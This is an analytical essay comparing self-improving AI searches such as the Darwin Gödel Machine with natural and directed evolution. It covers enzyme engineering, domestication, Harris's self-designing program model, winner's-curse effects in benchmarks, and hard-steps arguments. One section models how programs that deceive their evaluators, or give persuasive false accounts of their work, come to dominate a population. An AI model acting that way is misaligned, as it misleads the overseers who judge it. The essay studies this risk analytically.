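The procedure goes like this:

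1. Start with an enzyme that does something close to what is wanted.
2. Introduce random mutations into its gene.
3. Put the mutated genes into bacteria or yeast, which make the corresponding enzymes.
4. Measure how well each enzyme does the desired job.
5. Use the best as the starting point for the next round.

Step 4 involves a choice that is central to the difference between natural and artificial selection. Arnold could have made microbes live or die depending on their enzymes, which would have let her search thousands or even millions of variants in one experiment. She decided against it because survival didn't measure the properties she cared about, such as whether an enzyme makes one specific product, as she explains in *Innovation by Evolution* (Arnold, 2018). Her rule was "You get what you screen for," so she measured those properties directly. This meant a much smaller search, of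 a few thousand variants at a time, but it gave her control over what counted as success.

An early success involved subtilisin E, an enzyme that breaks down proteins and loses most of its activity in the solvent dimethylformamide. Arnold's group mutated it and screened the variants in increasing concentrations of the solvent. The final enzyme worked as well in 60% solvent as the original did without any, a 256-fold improvement. The group evaluated about 4,000 variants, according to Tomkova, Mirossay and Sedlak (2026) in *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation*. Arnold notes that a single good mutation might only double an enzyme's activity, but eight doublings multiply it by 256. She found that useful traits could emerge in fewer than ten generations, sometimes fewer than five. Natural routes to a new property can involve hundreds of changes, including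 some neutral or harmful at the time.

Later work went beyond improving what enzymes already do. Arnold's group took proteins from the cytochrome P450 family, which normally transfer oxygen, and supplied them with synthetic chemicals that organisms never encounter. Some of the proteins could build cyclopropanes, rings of three carbon atoms, by a reaction unknown in biology. Rounds of mutation and screening then made them good at it. This is better evidence than the maize that chosen selection can yield something new. But the chemists had the idea for the reaction. Arnold also says that "directed evolution can innovate when the innovation is already present," and these proteins had a trace of the ability before the first round.

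A screen can also select for the wrong trait. Many screens replace the enzyme's intended target with a modified molecule that glows after the reaction, because light is easy to detect. Tomkova and colleagues warn that the enzyme may adapt to the modified molecule instead of the intended one. It then passes the test but performs poorly in use, even though an enzyme cannot try to cheat.

Their review also describes a case that is hard to classify. In phage-assisted continuous evolution, or PACE, viruses that infect bacteria carry the gene for the enzyme. A virus can produce infectious offspring only if its enzyme does the desired job. In one set of experiments, the viruses went through about 200 rounds of evolution in eight days without anyone choosing which ones reproduced. Each lineage continued by leaving offspring, which fits the definition of natural selection. Yet researchers had built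 the link between the enzyme's activity and reproduction, and could have built a different one.

Deciding which lineages continue can mean picking the individuals that reproduce or setting the conditions under which they reproduce. In PACE, researchers set the conditions, but nobody picks the individuals. Developers of AI agents can likewise set the conditions and let a search program do all the picking, or let programs copy themselves inside a simulated world. A drawback of not picking, Tomkova and colleagues point out, is that when growth determines success, mutations elsewhere in the organism can spread because they help it grow, without improving the enzyme researchers are trying to evolve.

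### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use dog breeding to argue against Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. But they don't think this supports many predictions, because dog breeding also meets the conditions and has produced meek, obedient dogs.

Their framework comes from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in "Darwinian spaces". He treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A population that scores high on all of them is a paradigm case of natural selection. Marginal cases include an empire that grows at its neighbours'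 expense but never clearly reproduces.

Boudry and Friederich add a dimension that they consider the most important for AI, which is how far intelligent agents direct the process. They think agents' control over which variants are selected matters more than their control over which variants are created. Even if the variation is random, someone with foresight who controls selection can change what evolves.

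In a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, every child has exactly one parent, so the lines of descent are unusually clear. Boudry and Friederich observe that companies in the wider AI industry borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines and makes the process less Darwinian. But the search is still far from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution in how it is directed, because people set the tasks and the rule for choosing parents.

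Biologists commonly define domestication by who controls reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich count current AI systems as domesticated by this criterion. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that regain full control of their reproduction have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it could be very dangerous if AI systems began copying themselves and competing for resources without supervision.

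Domesticated organisms can still be dangerous or poorly understood. People have bred dogs to fight. Some potato breeding produced poisonous plants, probably because a dormant gene became active again, which the breeders could not have foreseen. The analogy supports the claim that the traits that spread depend on what selectors reward, but not that selectors know everything they are rewarding.

### Hendrycks's objection about competition

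Hendrycks anticipates this argument in an appendix, where he doubts that people who "select" AI systems have much real choice. A company that picks a slower or less capable system for the sake of safety may lose to one that doesn't, so competition mostly determines what it selects. He writes that human selection under such pressure is "easily interpreted as natural selection", and on this view nearly all industrial AI development proceeds that way. He also cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

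Boudry and Friederich reply that whether to call AI development "natural selection" is a verbal matter, but that an argument must use the term in the same sense throughout. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets a broad definition that includes dog breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection and not of breeding. Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always overrides what people want. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its inner workings are opaque.

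I think Hendrycks is right that pressure on the selectors can matter more than their intentions, and the reply doesn't remove that worry for the industry as a whole.

The argument from competition is weaker within a single run. Competition may explain why a company funds a coding agent and tests it on a well-known benchmark, but a fixed rule selected among the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. The system's developers could have changed that rule without losing any customers.

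### Harris's model of self-designing programs

Harris avoids the dispute over labels by separating what people control from what they don't. His model tracks a population of programs that design their own successors:

$$\mathbf{y}(t) = \mathbf{A}^t\,\mathbf{y}(0), \qquad \mathbf{A} = \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{F}$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}(t)$ lists how much of each program exists in generation $t$. $\mathbf{F}$ is a diagonal matrix of fitness values, where $f_m$ is the amount of computing that people allocate to the descendants of program $m$. The entry $Q_{nm}$ of $\mathbf{Q}$ is the probability that program $m$, when it designs a successor, designs program $n$. For a single program, one generation works out as

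$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

If one unit of a program has fitness 3 and designs program X a third of the time, it contributes one unit of X to the next generation.

People set $\mathbf{F}$ by deciding which programs run, but they don't set $\mathbf{Q}$. Each program's code determines which successors it proposes, and people can only decline to run them. In biology, $\mathbf{Q}$ describes small mutations that later mutations can undo. Harris instead arranges the programs in an endlessly branching tree, where redesign can be drastic and no program appears twice.

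The model leads to a measure of long-term success called the lineage exponent. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of program $n$'s descendants after $s$ generations, starting from one unit of $n$. Harris shows that it equals the lineage's average fitness in each generation, multiplied together. The lineage exponent is the growth factor per generation in the long run:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

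For example, suppose a population starts with one unit each of program A, which has fitness 4, and program B, which has fitness 2. Half of A's children have fitness 2 and half have fitness 0, so they average 1. Half of B's children have fitness 2 and half have fitness 4, so they average 3. All of A's grandchildren have fitness 1, and all of B's have fitness 3.

| Generation | A's lineage: amount | A's lineage: average fitness | B's lineage: amount | B's lineage: average fitness | A's share of the population |
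|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| 3 | 4 | – | 18 | – | 18% |

A is twice as fit as B, and after one generation A's lineage is twice as large as B's. By the third generation, B's lineage is more than four times the size of A's. If the averages stayed at 1 for A and 3 for B from then on, those would be the lineage exponents. A's share would then shrink towards zero, because its early advantage multiplies its total only once, by a fixed amount, while B's total is multiplied again in every generation.

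Wang and colleagues found something similar in experiments. An agent's own score only weakly predicts its success as a parent, although they measured that success by the agent's best descendant and not by the growth of its lineage. In both cases, whoever allocates the computing can reward a program for what it does now, but the long-run outcome also depends on the programs it will go on to design.

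### Why fitness can fall, and what locking adds

The model doesn't guarantee that fitness rises. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs one successor, and their fitness values could be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, approaching zero. Selection can't prevent this decline because each generation contains only one kind of program. Whoever controls $\mathbf{F}$ can only choose among the available designs, which helps little when they are all bad.

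Harris then looks for conditions that prevent this. Suppose every program has at least a fixed probability $\eta$ of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. Then the geometric mean of the population's fitness over time eventually stays at or above about $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the upper limit of the fitness the programs can reach. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $f^* = 10$, that floor is about 2. The average can still go up and down indefinitely.

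A stronger condition, $\eta$-locking, requires every program to have at least probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. Harris proves that under this condition, if reachable fitness has a finite limit, the population's average fitness converges to that limit, which is 10 in the example.

To see why, we can pick a level slightly below the limit of 10, such as 9. Locked copies with fitness above 9 multiply by more than 9 in every generation and produce only locked copies. Programs with fitness of 9 or less grow more slowly. Unlocked programs above 9 also fall behind, because at least a fifth of their offspring are locked, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 8. The locked group's share of the population therefore approaches 100%. The same reasoning works for any level closer to 10.

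This guarantee is discouraging for anyone hoping for endless innovation, because in the long run almost the whole population consists of programs that only copy themselves. A shrinking minority may still find better designs, but the theorem assumes that fitness has a ceiling. Harris shows that without a ceiling, average fitness will reach arbitrarily high values, though very unfit programs may remain a large part of the population.

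An archive provides some of the protection of locking, but from outside the agents. Because the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working agent, a bad generation can't erase the best one found so far. Unlike a locked copy, an archived agent can still have modified children, so the search can preserve it without giving up variation. The developers' power to revive lineages gives them this advantage over both natural selection and Harris's locked populations.

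In the model, programs can't combine code from separate lineages or change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population, though real systems do both. The second restriction excludes the agents in *Hyperagents*, which can look at earlier agents and their results before making an edit.

### When deceiving the evaluator pays

Fitness in the model is whatever earns a program computing resources, which may not be what people wanted to reward. Harris considers a case where it has two parts:

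$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Here $f_C$ is the part of a program's fitness that comes from real capability, and $f_D$ is the part that comes from deceiving the people who judge it. He assumes that the two are inherited independently, that locking holds and that fitness has a ceiling. Average fitness then converges to its highest reachable value, which requires both parts to be at their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 3, average fitness approaches 9, and the programs become as deceptive as they can be. An honest program with the highest capability has a fitness of only 6, so it is outcompeted. This can happen even if the people in charge don't want any deception, as long as their judgments reward it.

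Boudry and Friederich argued that for deception to count as a Darwinian outcome, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding, and that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect this. Harris's result provides part of a reason by showing that deception will build up if it increases fitness and the fitness function stays the same. The model doesn't cover whether designers would notice the deception and change the function. The result also depends on programs being able to deceive without losing capability. If they had to trade one for the other, the fittest programs might deceive less or not at all.

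Harris concludes that automated tests may be a safer basis for reproduction than human judgment. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as enzymes do when they adapt to a substitute molecule, but there would be no specific pressure to mislead people. A language model judge falls somewhere in between, because it is automated but might still give a higher score to an agent whose account of its work is persuasive and false.

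### Which premises this changes

The endless-innovation argument assumes that self-rewriting AI systems work the way evolution does. This is false about who decides which lineages continue, because evolution has no one who can end the run or rewrite the selection rule. The conclusion could still be true. Arnold's enzymes carry out reactions unknown in biology, so selection by people can produce real novelty. But each new reaction began with chemists choosing a new target. If AI searches resemble directed evolution in this respect, a search and the people who keep giving it new tasks might go on innovating together, which is a weaker claim than that a system would do so if left to itself.

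The difference affects how much the first premise of the hidden-objective argument matters. That premise says that evolution consistently favours whatever reproduces more, although nobody set it a goal. An engineered search usually doesn't require reasoning from evolution, because one can read the selection rule in the code. Searches without an explicit score are closer to PACE, where nobody ranks the candidates but researchers decided what reproduction would require. This supports the premise that such a search favours some candidates over others, but leaves open whether favouring them amounts to having an objective.

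Deliberate selection also affects the time argument, which assumes that engineered runs work like evolution with fewer candidates and less time. A breeder can select for one trait alone, and about 4,000 variants were enough for a 256-fold gain in an enzyme. Small, short searches can therefore achieve more than their size suggests when someone chooses the target well. However, the maize and the enzymes both started from products of billions of years of natural selection, and a self-improving agent likewise starts with a language model that people have trained.

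## Which runs get reported

Developers who control a search also decide what other people learn about it. They may run it several times and describe only one run. Within that run, they usually report the best of dozens or hundreds of candidates. They also choose which benchmark results to publish and when to stop the search, which could be just after a good score.

These choices needn't be dishonest. Anyone who wants a good coding agent should take the best one the search found. But readers go wrong when they treat its score as a measure of how good the agent is, or of what the search would produce if someone ran it again. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the question of which candidate looked best on the tasks the search used from the question of how well the chosen candidate would do on fresh tasks, on average, if someone repeated the whole procedure.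 With a single winning score, we can answer only the first question. The endless-innovation argument is about what to expect from self-rewriting systems in general, so it depends on the answer to the second.

### The best of eighty equal agents

Suppose a search produces 80 agents and every one of them truly solves 40% of tasks, so the search has achieved nothing. The developers test each agent on 60 tasks. Luck makes the scores vary, with a standard deviation of

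$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063$$

or about 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best agent should therefore score about 40 + 2.43 × 6.3 ≈ 55%, which is 33 tasks instead of 24. With 1,000 equal agents, the best would score about 60%.

A chart of the best score so far would also look like progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates that a search like this with 80 agents sets a new record 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/80, or about four, times after the first agent (slightly fewer in practice, because scores out of 60 often tie). The line on the chart rises in steps and never falls. Stopping at a lucky moment matters less for this chart than for one that shows the latest agent's score, which can go down again.

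Retesting the winner on 60 new tasks removes the excess from its expected score, which is 40% because its luck on the first 60 doesn't carry over. A single retest is still noisy, so a result of 46% or 34% would be unremarkable. The developers also have to leave out the old results. If they test the winner on 140 new tasks and pool all 200 results, it will have solved about 33 + 56 = 89 tasks, or 44.5%. Three tenths of the excess remains because 60 of the 200 results are the ones that made it the winner.

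The example assumes that each agent's luck is independent. Real agents usually attempt the same tasks, and if they all solve the easy ones and fail the hard ones, their scores vary less and the winner's excess is smaller. The calculation illustrates what noise could do, but the size of the effect in a real search has to be measured.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for jobs such as sorting questions into categories. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of tasks. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 tasks that the program had never used for selection. When the program selected on 16 tasks, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks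 than on the unused ones. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. With 64 tasks, close to the number in the example, it was about 7 points late in the run, after adjusting for how well the starting instruction did on the same tasks.

The gains could be entirely illusory. A newer model started from an already good instruction and made its selections using 16 tasks. The reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two benchmarks, but accuracy on unused tasks changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

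Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, as large as many of the real gains. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the results of whole runs. Their programs edited short instructions rather than agent code, so the numbers may not hold for systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, though the same statistical reasoning applies.

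### Checking the Darwin Gödel Machine

Noise can't explain most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench. If all 80 agents had been no better than the initial one, which solved 20%, the best would have scored about 33% on 60 tasks, and about 24% on all 200 after being tested on 140 more. Zhang and colleagues reported that their best agent scored 50%.

The Polyglot result shows stronger signs of luck. The best agent beat the initial one by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search, but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Selecting agents by noisy scores would produce such a gap, although the agents could also have adapted to those 50 tasks. The paper's abstract gives the full-benchmark scores, which are the better estimate.

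On SWE-bench, the program gave its top agents 140 extra tasks. This makes a fluke much less likely, but the final score pools the new tasks with the original 60, so luck on those 60 can still inflate it somewhat. All 200 tasks also come from just three software projects, with 153 from the web framework Django. An agent that had become good mainly at Django would pass this check.

Repeating the run also tests whether the search itself got lucky, for example by finding a useful edit early. Zhang and colleagues ran the search three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. They don't say which tasks these scores come from, but 38%, 42% and 42% on the 50-task set would give those figures. If so, the run in their main results scored lowest of the three, whereas developers picking their best run would have reported one of the others.

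Three runs are too few to show how much the outcome varies. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2.3 from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Each of the three scores is also the best from its own run, so averaging them doesn't remove the upward bias from picking the best.

The paper reports a single run on SWE-bench, probably because a run cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 on Polyglot.

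Transfer tests are the strongest safeguard against selection on noise, because the search can't have selected an agent for lucky results on tasks it never used. The best SWE-bench agent solved about twice as many Polyglot tasks as the initial agent. The evidence for transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench is weaker. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the initial agent solved 20.0%, a difference of nine tasks in 200, or about one standard error. With o3-mini in place of Claude, the SWE-bench agent scored 33.0% and the initial agent scored 23.0%.

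These results make it very likely that the SWE-bench run found a better agent. They can't show how often other runs would find one as good, because every transfer test from SWE-bench used an agent from that one run.

### Evolved scaffolds against a majority vote

A search can also pick the wrong candidate because of noise, in which case the developers end up with a worse agent as well as an inflated score. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this in searches for agent scaffolds. (Their mathematical experiments concern how much the search algorithm matters, which is a separate question.)

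They compared three ways of searching. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new scaffolds based on earlier ones. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is a more elaborate evolutionary search. The third and simplest method samples 50 scaffolds independently from a language model and keeps the best, with no evolution. It had the smallest budget, since ADAS could evaluate up to 90 scaffolds and ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60.

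Every scaffold used the small model GPT-4.1 nano to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and could call the model at most ten times per question. The searches scored scaffolds on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each. Gideoni and colleagues then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. For comparison, they wrote a scaffold by hand that asks the model each question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

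All three searches selected scaffolds whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions and was lower than majority vote's on the 2025 ones. Majority vote lost only about 5 points, so the 2025 questions may have been harder, but difficulty doesn't account for the whole drop.

Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times. Their scores fell even on the 2024 questions, which were the same as before, so harder questions can't explain the drop. The model answers differently from one attempt to the next, and the winning scaffolds had been lucky in the attempts that got them chosen. The extra evaluations also erased the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and the simplest method. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a run of the simplest method's scaffold.

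Repeating the same questions corrects for luck in the answers, but only testing on new questions can show whether a scaffold suits those 30 questions unusually well.

Giving every scaffold a long test would be expensive, so Gideoni and colleagues propose a cascade. The search gives all scaffolds a short test and retests only the best, say the top 20%, on more questions. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every scaffold the longer test. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests in stages.

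They also recommend choosing a scaffold by its probability of dominance, which is the chance that one run of it beats one run of each of its rivals. An average can hide how a scaffold usually performs. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, at 20.8%, but the first wins nine times out of ten. (Whether that makes the first one preferable depends on what the scaffold is for. Someone who can check answers and try again might want the second.)

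With both changes, the simplest method found a scaffold that beat every scaffold found without them. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which a programmer could write in a few lines. The experiment tested one small model on one kind of question, and tools like those the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved matter much more in software work than in short mathematics problems. But the result shows why a search should be compared with a simple baseline on a similar budget, since an evolved scaffold's high validation score would otherwise have looked like a discovery.

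### Single runs and private variants

Researchers retest final agents more often than they repeat whole searches. Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. By their count, 60% evaluated the result on tasks not used in selection, but only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns. In another count, 73% reported one run or didn't say how many. An AI assistant did most of this classification and seems to have been too generous. In a random sample that people checked, the figures were 45% rather than 60%, and 14% rather than 22%.

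A paper may report only one run because the researchers did only one, since many of these searches are expensive. Even so, a single run can mislead. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which is about detecting fake medical images, the study's best result was 87.0. When the researchers repeated that configuration with different random seeds, it scored 76.5 and 74.5. The average of the three was 79.3, no better than a version that did no learning.

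Self-improvement can make repeated runs of an experiment differ more than they otherwise would. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. Early luck affects what such an agent writes down, which affects everything it does afterwards. Across three runs of each experiment, results varied more than those of an agent without notes in 17 of 24 cases. On one set of 180 web tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs rose from 4.4 to 7.8 points with one of the two note-taking methods.

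The order of the tasks mattered too. One method gained 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which happens to start with easier ones, and lost 4.5 points when Ye and colleagues shuffled them. Earlier work had mostly used the usual order, so an order nobody had deliberately chosen had helped the method look good.

The clearest evidence that developers discard results comes from finished models, not evolutionary searches. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

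Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. But a company that could publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their motives.

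Some researchers do publish their failures. Georgiev and colleagues (2025) applied the evolutionary system AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures along with the successes.

### Earth as a selected run

Biological evolution may have a similar problem, even though nobody ran it on a thousand planets and published the best result. Evolution can only be studied from a planet where it produced someone able to study it. If life on most planets never gets beyond microbes, Earth's history could be as unrepresentative of evolution as the winning agent's score is of the 80 equal agents.

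The astrophysicist Brandon Carter used this idea in *The Anthropic Principle and its Implications for Biological Evolution* (1983) to explain a coincidence. The Sun's steady burning lasts about 10 billion years in total, and intelligent life appeared on Earth roughly halfway through. Evolution and the burning of stars have no obvious connection, so it would be odd if they had similar timescales. If evolution normally needed much less time than stars provide, intelligence would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that evolution normally needs much more time, so on most suitable planets the star stops burning steadily before intelligence appears, and observers exist only on the few planets where it appeared unusually quickly.

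The usual version of the argument supposes that intelligence requires $n$ hard steps in order. A step is hard if its average waiting time $\tau_i$ is much longer than the time $T$ for which the planet stays habitable. The chance that all of them happen in time is approximately

$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,\tau_1 \tau_2 \cdots \tau_n}$$

For example, suppose a planet stays habitable for 6 billion years and two steps have average waits of 100 billion and 1,000 billion years. With times in billions of years, $P$ is 36/(2 × 100 × 1,000) = 0.00018, or about one planet in 5,600.

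On the planets that succeed, the first step takes 2 billion years on average, the second takes another 2 billion, and 2 billion are left over. Observers can't tell from these dates that the second step is ten times harder. A very unlikely event has about the same chance of happening in any given million years, so learning that it happened before the deadline gives them almost no information about when it happened. The average gaps are therefore all $T/(n+1)$. If both steps were a thousand times harder, successful planets would be a million times rarer, but their histories would look the same.

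The time left over gives a rough estimate of $n$. With Carter's figures, 5 of the 10 billion years remain, which suggests about one hard step. By later estimates, the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years. That makes $T$ about 5.5 billion years and suggests four or five hard steps.

*A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright, 2025) challenges the model by rejecting Carter's assumption that evolution's timescale is unrelated to the planet's. Animals need oxygen, for example, and Earth's atmosphere had too little of it for most of the planet's history. Evolution may have taken each major step fairly soon after conditions allowed it, in which case people appeared when they did because Earth took that long to become suitable.

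Supporters of hard steps often point to innovations that seem to have happened only once, such as the complex cells that animals and plants are made of. Mills and colleagues reply that other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving a trace. The first lineage to succeed could also have taken over the available habitats and prevented later attempts. These possibilities weaken the inference from "happened once" to "very unlikely", though they don't show that the steps were easy.

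In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined how observer selection affects a related argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. They found that the effect depends partly on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist. If the universe is large enough to contain observers whether or not intelligence evolves easily, finding intelligence on one's own planet is little evidence that it does. The self-indication assumption adds that a hypothesis becomes more credible in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. If intelligence arises on one planet in ten, there are a million times as many observers as if it arises on one in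 ten million, so one's own existence strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Many philosophers find this too strong, because it would let someone become nearly certain of a theory about the universe without observing the universe.

Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence that observer selection doesn't affect. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was probably a small, simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses later became good at learning and solving problems. Human existence didn't depend on this, so observer selection can't explain it. The octopus case suggests that evolving a sophisticated nervous system from a simple one isn't extraordinarily unlikely, although both lineages inherited the results of any improbable steps that came before. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the argument mostly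 holds.

### From one success to a typical run

The first premise of the endless-innovation argument, that evolution has kept producing new and significant things, is still true of Earth. Clune's existence proof also holds, however many failures went unseen. But the next step in the argument is that self-rewriting systems can do the same because they work like evolution. If this is a prediction about the systems people build, it depends on evolution being inventive in a typical run.

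If Carter was right, life on most planets would go billions of years without taking the next major step, and a search that really did work like evolution would probably stall too. If Mills and colleagues are right, such steps may be common, but only on planets whose conditions keep changing in the right ways. Developers would then have to give their search an equivalent of those changing conditions, and running it longer on the same tasks might not be enough.

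Observer selection explains at most the steps needed for observers to exist. It doesn't explain orchids, beetles or the venom of cone snails, so Earth provides some fair evidence that life keeps diversifying once complex cells exist. This supports the first premise for a process that has already got past its hardest stage. It is an open question whether a coding agent with a fixed language model is in that position.

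Biologists can repeat evolution on a small scale with replicate populations of bacteria, but they can't rerun the history of life on Earth to see what usually happens. Developers can repeat an entire search whenever they can afford to. At the 2025 price, ten runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench would have cost about $220,000, and publishing all ten would have shown how such a search typically turns out, without an analogy to evolution.

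## Benchmark scores and reproductive success

Repeating a search would show what scores it typically reaches, but not how much those scores matter. Developers choose the benchmark and its scoring rule before the search starts, so every agent is judged by a standard set before the agent existed.

Biological fitness, unlike a benchmark score, isn't measured against a standard written in advance. Biologists find out which wolf traits were fit by counting offspring, or they predict a trait's fitness from how it works. That fitness can change when prey gets faster or winters get colder.

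### A search with a distant target

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program that illustrates the difference. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), he considered how long random typing would take to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". Each of the line's 28 characters could be one of 26 letters or a space, so the chance of typing it correctly in one attempt is 1 in $27^{28}$, or about 1 in $10^{40}$.

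Dawkins's program began with a random string and made copies of it with occasional errors. It kept the copy most like the target line, copied that one, and repeated the process. His first run reached the target in 43 generations, and two others took 64 and 41.

Dawkins's weasel program shows how much it helps to keep partial successes, as he intended. He also warned that it was misleading, because it selects strings for their resemblance to a target phrase, while evolution has no distant target. A partial eye spreads only if it already helps the animal, for example by letting it tell light from dark.

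A coding benchmark falls somewhere between Dawkins's weasel program and natural selection. The weasel program had its target phrase written into it, so it couldn't discover anything. SWE-bench doesn't specify the best scaffold, and an agent earns points for the tasks it can solve now, much as a partly evolved eye already helps the animal that has it. But developers chose the tasks before the first agent ran, and the tasks don't change in response to what agents do.

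### Is reproduction an objective?

Evolution has no target phrase, and Stanley and Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that reproduction isn't its objective either. They define an objective as something a search hasn't achieved yet and is meant to get closer to. The first cells could already reproduce, and all later life has met the same requirement in different ways, so they regard survival and reproduction as a constraint on what evolution can keep.

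The Darwin Gödel Machine has both a constraint and an objective in this sense. A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, whatever its benchmark score. The formula for choosing parents then favours agents with higher scores.

Natural selection not only requires organisms to reproduce but also favours those that leave more surviving offspring than others. A rabbit that leaves two surviving offspring has met the requirement to reproduce, but if its neighbours leave four each, its descendants will make up a shrinking share of the population. Stanley and Lehman accept that organisms compete, but they credit evolution's inventiveness mainly to lineages that escaped competition by finding a new way to live.

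The biologist Alan Grafen comes close to the opposite view. Biologists who study animal behaviour often write as if animals were trying to maximize their fitness, and Grafen wanted to know whether population genetics justifies this. His Formal Darwinism project proves links between changes in gene frequencies and the mathematics of optimization. If every individual is already doing the best it can, selection doesn't change gene frequencies and no available alternative would spread. If some individuals do better than others, selection shifts gene frequencies towards those of the more successful.

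These results don't show that a population will ever reach the optimum. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that neither Grafen's links nor Fisher's theorem, derived below, establishes a general principle of maximization. He thinks biologists would do better to look for principles that hold under stated conditions, then check whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

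The philosopher Samir Okasha asks in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) when it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal. He thinks its traits must at least work towards the same end. Some genes break this unity by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm, even when they harm the animal. Okasha also separates treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one. The hidden-objective argument requires natural selection itself to have an objective, but Grafen's theory could be correct and still only justify treating organisms as if they had one.

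### When average fitness rises and when it falls

The best mathematical case for an objective would be a proof that selection always increases fitness. The Price equation, introduced earlier, shows how close selection comes to this. Harris derives it for a population in which type $n$ has share $x_n$, fitness $f_n$ and trait value $z_n$:

1. Selection changes the share of type $n$ to $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}} = x_n f_n/\langle f\rangle$, where $\langle f\rangle$ is average fitness. A type with twice the average fitness doubles its share.
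2. If the offspring of type $n$ have an average trait value of $z'_n$, the average in the next generation is $\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}} z'_n$.
3. Subtracting the present average, $\sum_n x_n z_n$, and rearranging gives

$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_n (x_n^{\mathrm{sel}} - x_n)\,z_n + \sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}(z'_n - z_n)$$

4. The first sum equals $\sum_n x_n\,(f_n/\langle f\rangle - 1)\,z_n$. Since $f/\langle f\rangle$ averages exactly 1, this is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait.

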